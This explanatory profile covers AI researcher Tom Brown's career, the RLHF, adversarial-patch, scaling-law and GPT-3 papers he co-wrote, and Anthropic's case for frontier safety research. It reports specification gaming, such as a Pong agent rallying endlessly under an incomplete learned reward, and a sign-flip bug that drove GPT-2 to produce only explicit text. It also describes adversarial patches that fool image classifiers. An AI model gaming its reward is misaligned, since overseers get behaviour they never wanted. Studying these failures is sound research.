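# Tom Brown of GPT-3 and Anthropic: his work and views on scaling and safety

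## Who is Tom Brown, and how did he come to work on AI?

Tom B. Brown is an engineer and AI researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and is now its Chief Compute Officer. Before that he worked at OpenAI, where he was the first of 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which allows it to write and answer questions. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes those numbers to improve the outputs. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. "Few-shot" means that the model does a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.

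Brown's views matter mostly because of those two jobs. The GPT-3 team bet that a much bigger model, trained with much more compute, would be much better. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips and data centres that supply it. Anthropic now trains frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, and Brown is responsible for the compute behind them. He also says he came into the field to help with AI safety.

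He has spoken in public only a few times. The main occasions are these:

- A talk on GPT-3 in August 2020, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*. He credits almost the whole OpenAI team for the project and calls his own link to the research on scaling laws tangential. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute.
- A conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, transcribed in heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*. Much of it concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy tying the development and release of more capable models to safety measures. The profile *Tom Brown* on the site CEOInterviews.AI dates the conversation to January 2025.
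- An interview with Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce.
- A 35-minute interview on the Lightcone podcast, Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), which came out on 19 August 2025. Y Combinator, or YC, funds and coaches startups.
- A talk with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 meeting in September 2026. The news agency's report, IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), gets his job wrong in the headline.
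- A panel with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk at the White House launch of America.gov on 29 September 2026.

Brown gave all his accounts of his early career while at Anthropic, a company with an interest in its founders' safety motives, and about a decade after the events. The papers he co-wrote between 2017 and 2019 are a useful check on those accounts.

### From startups to OpenAI

Brown studied computational cognitive science at MIT, according to OpenAI's *Team update*, a notice welcoming new staff. The fullest account of what followed is in the Lightcone interview, which InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* reproduces as a machine transcript. In the summer of 2009, aged 21, he became the first employee of two friends' startup. He says being at school had been like being a dog waiting for someone to fill the bowl, while people in a startup were wolves who had to hunt. He went back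 to finish his studies, then joined the mobile advertising company MoPub as its first engineer, where he struggled as a programmer. In the winter of 2012, he and a friend went through YC with their own company, which aimed to make software easier to run on servers. Brown left halfway through because he hadn't found a mission in it that he wanted to work on for life.

Brown next worked at Grouper, which arranged dates between two groups of three friends. OpenAI's notice and The Org's business profile, *Tom Brown*, both list him as Grouper's co-founder and chief technology officer. But Brown refers to Michael Waxman as the founder and says they were introduced after Brown left the earlier company, so the co-founder title may reflect his standing at Grouper more than a role in starting it.

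He left Grouper in June 2014, when he was burnt out and its revenue was falling. That year some friends told him that AI might reach human level within their lifetimes, perhaps in the next 50 years. According to IANS's report of his G20 talk, the idea seemed far-fetched to him, but he thought that if it came true it would be "the biggest, most important thing that ever happens to humanity". He reasoned that the industrial revolution had changed what people's bodies were needed for, and that minds matter more than bodies.

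He did not act on it at once. He spent a summer building an art car, ran out of money and wavered for about six months between AI and another startup. Other friends thought the plan sounded "weird and bad", and compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had doubts too, because he had got a B minus, or possibly a C plus, in linear algebra. He saw three places to do the work: DeepMind, Google Brain and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies AI safety. He reckoned he needed six months of study to be useful to them, and he paid for it with a three-month contract at the streaming company Twitch. He took an online course in machine learning, tried competition problems on the site Kaggle, read a linear algebra textbook and practised on a graphics processor bought with YC credits.

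OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges (Future of Life Institute, *OpenAI announced*, 2015). Brown immediately wrote to Greg Brockman, a co-founder he knew because Brockman had been an enthusiastic user of Grouper, and offered to mop floors. Brockman replied that few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems (making many computers work as one). He put Brown in touch with a researcher, evidently the OpenAI adviser Pieter Abbeel, who helped him plan his study. A couple of months later, OpenAI needed someone to turn the video game StarCraft into a training environment and brought Brown in to do it. He did no machine learning there for the first nine months.

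The transcript of the co-founders' conversation has no speaker names, but one speaker whose history matches Brown's gives the same reason for joining. He had worked in startups, was "not great at math" and wanted to help with AI safety. Some advisers had told him he would need to be very good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, but people at OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering.

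On Lightcone, Brown guesses that he joined OpenAI a year after leaving Grouper, which would be mid-2015, before OpenAI was public. The date given in the co-founders' conversation, 2016, fits the rest of his account. Both in that conversation and at the G20, he counts himself among the first 20 or so employees. He says he stayed a year, spent a year at Google Brain and then came back. A paper from June 2017 lists no employer for him, and one from December 2017 lists a Google address. Brown and Olsson (2018) signed *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* as Google Brain research engineers on 13 September 2018. By September 2019 he was publishing from OpenAI again. Since he dates the build-up to GPT-3 to 2018 and 2019, he most likely returned in the last months of 2018.

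### Learning from human preferences

Four papers from these years are relevant to safety. An author list shows a person's position but not what he contributed, so the findings below are attributed to the teams.

Brown is the third of six authors on the earliest of these papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that earn more. Somebody has to write a formula for the reward first, and for a task like scrambling an egg nobody knows how. If the formula is rough, the agent may score well without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues connect this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values.

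Their answer was to learn the reward from people's choices. The agent tries things out, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with those choices. The agent then trains on the scores, which yields new clips to compare, and so on round the loop. The link between scores and choices is a formula:

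P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A depends only on the difference between these totals. It is 50% when they are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1, and about 95% when A leads by 3. Chess ratings are used to predict the winner of a game in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that people made. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

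In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that the authors themselves made in less than an hour. On a set of standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were weaker, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so exact comparisons between results deserve little weight.

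In one of the paper's experiments, the team collected all its comparisons at the start and none during training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, so an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless rallies.

### Fooling image classifiers

At Google Brain, Brown worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) lists him first of five authors, with a note recording an equal contribution. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. Brown and his colleagues instead made a garish sticker that an attacker can print and place next to any object. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on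 the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

To make the patch, the team pasted it into many pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, each time adjusting its pixels to raise the probability of "toaster". The resulting patch works against almost any background, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. The team explained that a classifier has to give one label to a picture containing several things, so it learns to detect the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real toaster. It worked less well on a phone app whose model the team could not access, where it had to fill a good part of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later paper on defences, credits Brown and colleagues with introducing this kind of attack and notes a concurrent paper on a purely digital version.

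The patch is as much a security result as a safety one. The safety motive is plainer in the follow-up, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Brown, Carlini and colleagues, with Brown listed first of six. They wanted systems that never make confident mistakes, whether because of an attacker or by accident, such as a self-driving car that is wrongly sure nobody is in front of it. They proposed a contest on a task any person can do, telling a bird from a bicycle. A defender would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its full code and could submit any image, provided that human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. The model could abstain on every hostile image, but a single confident wrong answer would eliminate it. To prevent anyone from winning by always abstaining, a model would also have to classify 80% of a set of ordinary pictures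 correctly. The first defender whose model lasted 90 days would win half the prize pool.

The organisers wanted models to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up before the contest opened. The project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists warm-up results from September and October 2018 and describes the contest as upcoming.

### From robots to language

Back at OpenAI, Brown was the fourth of eight authors on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which applied the preference method to language models. The approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards outputs that people prefer in comparisons. It was common enough by 2023 that *Direct Preference Optimization* offered a simpler replacement, describing RLHF as complex and often unstable.

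Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model trained against the reward model. Left to itself, a model trained in this way drifts into gibberish that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, which lowers the score of text the original model would hardly ever have written.

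The model learned style from 5,000 comparisons. It continued passages from books by 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and people preferred its "positive and happy" continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, and the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but they liked the article's first three sentences even more. The researchers suspected that labellers had been checking for copying as a quick way to verify accuracy, which would have taught the model to copy.

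While the researchers were training a model to write positive continuations, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training now pushed the model towards the lowest ratings. That alone would normally have produced nonsense, but the same error also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The labellers followed their instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, just as a worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line.

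## What did the scaling laws and GPT-3 show, and how have they held up?

Around the time Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 on people's preferences, another group at OpenAI was measuring how language models improve as they grow. GPT-2 could already attempt translation and summarisation without being trained to do either. It did both badly, but its scores rose with its size, as Brown pointed out in his August 2020 talk. Nobody knew how far that would continue.

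### The 2020 scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They also varied the number and width of the layers. They scored each model by its loss on text it had not seen. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token given a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and one given a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction.

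The losses fitted simple formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the first formula, N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. This formula applies when the model has ample text and training time. In the second, C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. This formula applies when the compute budget goes to a model of the best size for that budget.

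Formulas of this form are called power laws. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. These are small gains for a lot of money, but they were regular, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison.

The result that mattered most for GPT-3 was how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. Most extra compute should therefore go into a larger model, and training should stop early, while the loss is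 still about 10% above the level where it would settle. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Brown, the fourth of the ten authors, helped build the optimised transformer code for the experiments.

The team had no theory to explain the laws, and they found a contradiction in them. If training data grows as slowly as the team recommended, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than that amount of data allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which Brown also co-authored, found similar laws for images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems.

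### The Chinchilla revision

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained more than 400 models. In one of their three analyses, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss at each budget. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew roughly as C^0.5, where C is the compute budget.

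| With ten times the compute | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times | 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times |
| 2022 rule | 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times | 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times |

In both rows the two factors multiply to ten, because compute is proportional to model size times data. The gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. With a hundred times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times larger and the 2022 rule gives one 10 times larger.

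To test their rule, the team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task the team tried, though they acknowledged that they had compared only two large training runs.

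Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

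Later researchers found further causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the gap to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out the vocabulary parameters. These make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to the 2020 result by copying its set-up, including a long warm-up at the start of training and a parameter count that omits the last layer.

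The 2022 paper also had a flaw. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that one of the three published fits did not match them. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent for that fit between 0.454 and 0.455, a remarkably narrow range for a few hundred training runs. The other two analyses, which do not depend on that fit, support equal scaling.

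### GPT-3

The GPT-3 team used the 2020 rule to plan their model. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, called GPT-3, was ten times the size of any earlier model that uses all its parameters on every token. About 60% of the text the models saw came from a filtered crawl of the web. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, English Wikipedia and two collections of books, Books1 and Books2. Authors suing OpenAI allege that Books2 came from pirate libraries. Their suits have been combined with those of news publishers, and the Authors Alliance, a non-profit, reported in November 2026 that the combined suits were still pending.

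At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task by training it further on thousands of examples. The GPT-3 team wanted to know how well a model could do from the prompt alone. They compared prompts with several examples (few-shot, usually 10 to 100), one example (one-shot), and only an instruction (zero-shot).

The LAMBADA test shows how solved examples in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, but it isn't told that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so it may offer another reasonable continuation. The team rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones in the prompt. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one solved question, GPT-3's accuracy fell.

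| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5% | 45.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% |

The earlier systems in the two question-answering rows could look things up, while GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters. GPT-3 was worst at comparing two pieces of text. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

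In the few-shot arithmetic tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and under 10% of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only half the time, so the skill appeared rather suddenly even though the loss had fallen smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that this might happen. The GPT-3 team searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes like forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating more than remembering.

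The team also tested whether people could recognize GPT-3's writing. GPT-3 wrote articles of about 200 words from the headlines and subheadings of 25 news stories, and around 80 Americans judged whether a person or a machine had written each one they saw. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 86% for deliberately bad articles from a small model. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. The participants judged quickly and had no way to check facts, and the team noted that factual errors were one sign that a machine had written an article.

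### Brown's part in it

Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah are listed first on the GPT-3 paper, with equal credit. According to its contributions section, Brown was in the group that built the large models and the training infrastructure, including the methods for splitting one model across many chips. He also ran pre-training experiments, worked on the software for testing the models and helped write the paper. The same section credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. A press statement about the paper describes Brown's job as the "efficient scaling of neural networks".

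In the 2020 talk, Brown calls himself an "end consumer" of the scaling laws and presents GPT-3 as a test of three predictions: that the loss would keep falling with scale, that bigger models would gain more from examples in the prompt, and that a lower loss would mean better results on actual tasks. Before the training run, he gave the first prediction about a 60% chance. He says the physicists behind the scaling laws were more confident that the straight-line trend would continue.

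All three came out broadly as predicted. The loss stayed close to the earlier trend line, bending only slightly. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grew with model size, and scores improved on most tasks but not all.

### The team's own cautions

Training text taken from the web may contain the answers to the tests later used to score a model. The GPT-3 team tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left many in, and they could not afford to train the model again. Instead, they excluded every test question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 13 words, and scored GPT-3 on the remainder. The score hardly changed on most tests. It fell by about three points on both PIQA, a test of everyday physics, and Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, and the team marked those results with an asterisk. They dropped several other tests because the training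 text contained almost all of them.

Brown and colleagues also described the model's limits. Its longer texts repeated or contradicted themselves, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. They thought next-token prediction alone would probably run into limits, because it treats every token as equally important and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They proposed adding human preferences, reinforcement learning and images.

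The GPT-3 paper lists disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays as possible misuses. Brown and his co-authors had been watching forums where people discuss such schemes, and had found few experiments with language models and no successful uses since GPT-2. They judged that low- and mid-skilled groups were not an immediate threat, but said more reliable models could change this.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reported gender and religious bias in the model. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a male word than a female one. It also associated words like "terrorism" with Islam more than with other religions. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2. Running the trained model took far less energy, at around 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of text.

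### The August 2020 talk

In his talk to researchers, including members of the team behind Google's T5 language model, Brown divided GPT-3's limitations into two sets. He thought further work could fix the first set. He called the model "incredibly expensive and inconvenient", because it cost a lot to train and run and needed a "crazy distributed system". He also said that its architecture was outdated compared with T5's, and that it was guessing at random on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. This slightly understated its performance, since GPT-3 scored 40% on the hardest of those tests, where chance gives 33%.

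The second set worried him more. Nobody could work out what was going on inside the model. It was not robust, by which he meant that its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right and that unfamiliar inputs could make it behave very strangely. It kept the biases of its training data. He said these were problems with deep learning in general and that GPT-4 probably wouldn't solve them.

He asked more researchers to work on them, since any progress would be a public good that every lab could use at once. He wanted research groups to keep talking to each other, partly so that news of anything worrying would spread. He also suggested that everyone spend two hours writing down what they expected from AI and what would change their mind. He predicted that AI would probably "permeate every aspect of our lives" within five to ten years.

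### How people received it

OpenAI did not release the model. Developers could use it only through a private API, a service that takes in prompts and sends back text, as the investment firm a16z explained in July 2020 on its podcast *16 Minutes on the News #37*. Outside researchers could not examine the model's parameters, which was awkward because its makers were asking for help in understanding it. OpenAI replied that few organisations could run so large a model anyway, and that an API allowed it to cut off people who misused the model. The second point is stronger, because more organisations were bound to become able to run such models.

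Critics also complained that GPT-3 contained no new idea. Brown more or less agreed, saying in his talk that the main innovation was making the model very big. The paper still won one of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. The award committee was surprised that scale alone could give such results, and praised the paper's discussion of the technology's wider effects.

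Critics also doubted that few-shot learning is really learning, since the examples might only help the model recognise a task it met in training. The GPT-3 team raised this doubt too and did not settle it. The ability to translate must come from training, because no one could learn French from a page of examples. The team's best evidence that GPT-3 learns from the examples came from artificial puzzles. When they inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, so the model probably learned some of this improvement from the examples.

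The biggest argument was over the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making neural networks larger is enough, or nearly enough, to make them generally intelligent. Some researchers had pointed out that doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5% on the LAMBADA benchmark, and concluded that scale was not the way forward. The GPT-3 team responded with a gain of 8 points, which the model achieved without being given any examples. An essay on Gwern Branwen's website, *scaling hypothesis* (2020), went much further and accused sceptical experts of caring mostly about staying respectable, but it left open whether the 2020s would bring a levelling-off or a "singularity".

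Doubters gave too much weight to one company's choices when they replied that Google, which had invented the transformer, would surely have built such a model already if scale were the answer. But GPT-3 also provided little evidence about timelines. It showed that one curve continued for another two orders of magnitude in model size, and no one knew what loss would correspond to human-level ability. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, a forum comment, shows which parts were easy to foresee. The predictions were right about the year of release and fairly close on the amount of text, but wrong that the model would also train on pictures.

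### What has held

The prediction that loss falls steadily with scale has held up much better than the 2020 advice on how to allocate compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that other researchers have reproduced the Chinchilla result and found it robust to sizable perturbations. The resulting rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the change of rule as itself a form of progress and derives a formula for how much compute a developer saves by switching.

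Developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA-3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the 6 × N × D formula, that took more than twice GPT-3's training compute, though the model is less than a twentieth of the size. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a small model trained for longer can be the better choice when that cost is included. This approach has addressed a good part of Brown's complaint about expense, at least for running models.

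The press statement on GPT-3 also included the prediction that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling", which was wrong, or at least very early. Developers have kept using more compute and getting better models. The statement was right that scale would need new ideas to go with it. The paper proposed three additions, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning and images, and all are now standard. Brown was right that the first set of problems could be solved. Models then failed at five-digit sums, and their successors now prove new theorems.

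The problems in his second set have persisted well past GPT-4. In late 2026, researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at an answer, and the best models still state falsehoods confidently and show bias from their training data. The ten years he gave for AI to reach every aspect of life end in 2030.

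## Why did he leave OpenAI, and does safety research need a lab at the frontier?

Brown was still an OpenAI researcher when he gave his August 2020 talk. Around that autumn, he and Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, told an investor they were thinking of starting a company.

### Leaving OpenAI

At the G20 meeting in September 2026, Brown traced Anthropic's founding to the scaling laws, which he described as a recipe for reaching a given level of intelligence. Human-level AI had seemed perhaps 50 years away, but he and his colleagues came to expect it in "on the order of under 10 years", he said, according to IANS.

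On the Lightcone podcast, in the transcript that InfoCaptor reproduces, Brown said he had never before seen a trend follow a straight line over 12 orders of magnitude (the 2020 paper put it at more than seven). It convinced him to move all his work into scaling. A colleague, Danny Hernandez, had also measured how fast better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for training. Brown put the two trends together and expected models to become much more intelligent within a few years. He was recalling this five or six years later, but his account fits the forecast in his 2020 talk.

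OpenAI was scaling up too, so expecting fast progress was not in itself a reason to leave. Brown's fuller explanation is about the people in OpenAI's safety and scaling groups, which both reported to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. He says these groups took the scaling laws more seriously than anyone else there. They thought humanity would eventually hand control to AI, and they wanted an institution that could "handle the weight of that". He doesn't say what OpenAI was doing wrong. Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". But The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) reports that her brother left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely, and one founder says in the co-founders' conversation that they couldn't continue their work where they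 were.

Brown says it "wasn't clear at all" to him that leaving was right for the world, though in hindsight he thinks it was a good choice. Another founder, unnamed in the transcript on heuristi.ca, was reluctant to leave because more AI labs might be bad for the world, and argued for a long time that they should set up a non-profit to do only safety research.

The seven founders in that conversation are Brown, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. All but Daniela Amodei and Olah co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, as did Benjamin Mann, whom Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* also calls a co-founder. Brown says about 25 people from OpenAI had joined within a few months. By the end of 2021, eight of the 31 GPT-3 authors were publishing from Anthropic.

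The plan depended on compute from the start. The investor Anjney Midha recalls, in a conversation with Dario Amodei, that Amodei and Brown called him about three years earlier (Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*). When he asked what they needed, Amodei said about "$500". Midha thought he could find $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million. A safety institute that studied other people's models would not have needed nearly that much. The first funding Anthropic announced, in May 2021, was $124 million, according to Matuschak's notes in *Anthropic AI*. Brown's two main projects that year were building the software to train a model and getting the compute to run it.

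### The argument for a frontier safety lab

In a March 2022 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei described the founders' bet as "scaling plus safety". The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. Very capable AI is coming soon, whoever builds it. Brown has said the first half of this many times. The second half is more often Dario Amodei's point.
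2. The most dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. Anthropic's statement of its position, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), makes this claim. Brown has come close to it: on Lightcone he calls interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a long-term bet, because today's models "aren't that scary" but later ones will be.
3. Researchers therefore need capable models to study. This also comes from Anthropic, and Brown hasn't argued it at any length.
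4. Such models cost so much that the lab has to be a business. Several founders say this in their joint conversation.
5. A successful business can change how its competitors behave. The founders call this a "race to the top". The transcript mostly leaves its speakers unnamed, but Dario Amodei is its main advocate.

Amodei also says safety research needs capable models because its tools are themselves AI. He told Midha that people who worked on safety theory separately from AI development had not been very successful, and that the useful advances had come where AI helped to make AI safe. A strong model can judge another model's answers or help to interpret a weaker one. In the co-founders' conversation, he also says the whole reason for scaling up language models was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. That probably overstates the history, since the GPT-3 paper hardly presents the model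 that way. But the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 support the technical point, since that small model mostly learned to copy when trained to summarize.

The race to the top works only if the lab does well commercially. One founder compares safety measures to seat belts, which other carmakers copied. Another says failing nobly would leave the decisions to people who don't care about safety. By Brown's account, it wasn't clear that Anthropic would succeed until Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved popular with programmers in 2024, so for its first three years the company was relying on market influence it didn't yet have.

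### What the early Anthropic papers show

Brown is a co-author of many of Anthropic's first papers, usually with 20 to 50 others. The papers contain little about his own views, but they test the claim that safety research needs frontier models.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, gives some of the best support for the claim, citing how suddenly GPT-3's arithmetic improved with model size. Models with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model got 80%. If a dangerous ability appeared that suddenly, tests on small models would give no warning.

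Some of that jump comes from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. When p rises from 0.43 to 0.93, p³ rises from 8% to 80%. Someone scoring single digits would have seen the ability coming while the models were still small, but that only works for abilities people have thought to measure.

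Three other papers found safety methods that work better in larger models, or only in them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. People judged helpfulness in some conversations and harm in others. The training made small models worse at standard language tests. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompt had no examples and left them about the same when the prompt had a few. Anyone with only small models would have concluded that this training reduces ability, which gives developers a reason to skip it.

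*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model instead of people to judge harm. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, it chose the better of two replies according to a principle, and these choices replaced human comparisons in RLHF. The method needs a model that judges well, and larger models judged better. The team expected models above 52 billion parameters to judge about as well as reward models trained on human choices.

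*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model will avoid stereotypes and discrimination when asked to. The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, and asking began to help at about 22 billion.

These papers show that safety research needs fairly large models, but not that it needs the largest. Thirteen billion parameters is about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size, 22 billion is an eighth and 52 billion is under a third. In 2022 Meta gave researchers access to OPT, and an international project released BLOOM, both about as large as GPT-3. Outsiders could then have done much of this work on models that somebody else had paid for. They could not have done so in early 2021, because OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters to itself and the open models of that kind were far smaller. So the argument that safety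 research needs a lab at the frontier was stronger when Brown left OpenAI than it was two years later. It may become strong again whenever the newest models do something that older ones don't, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

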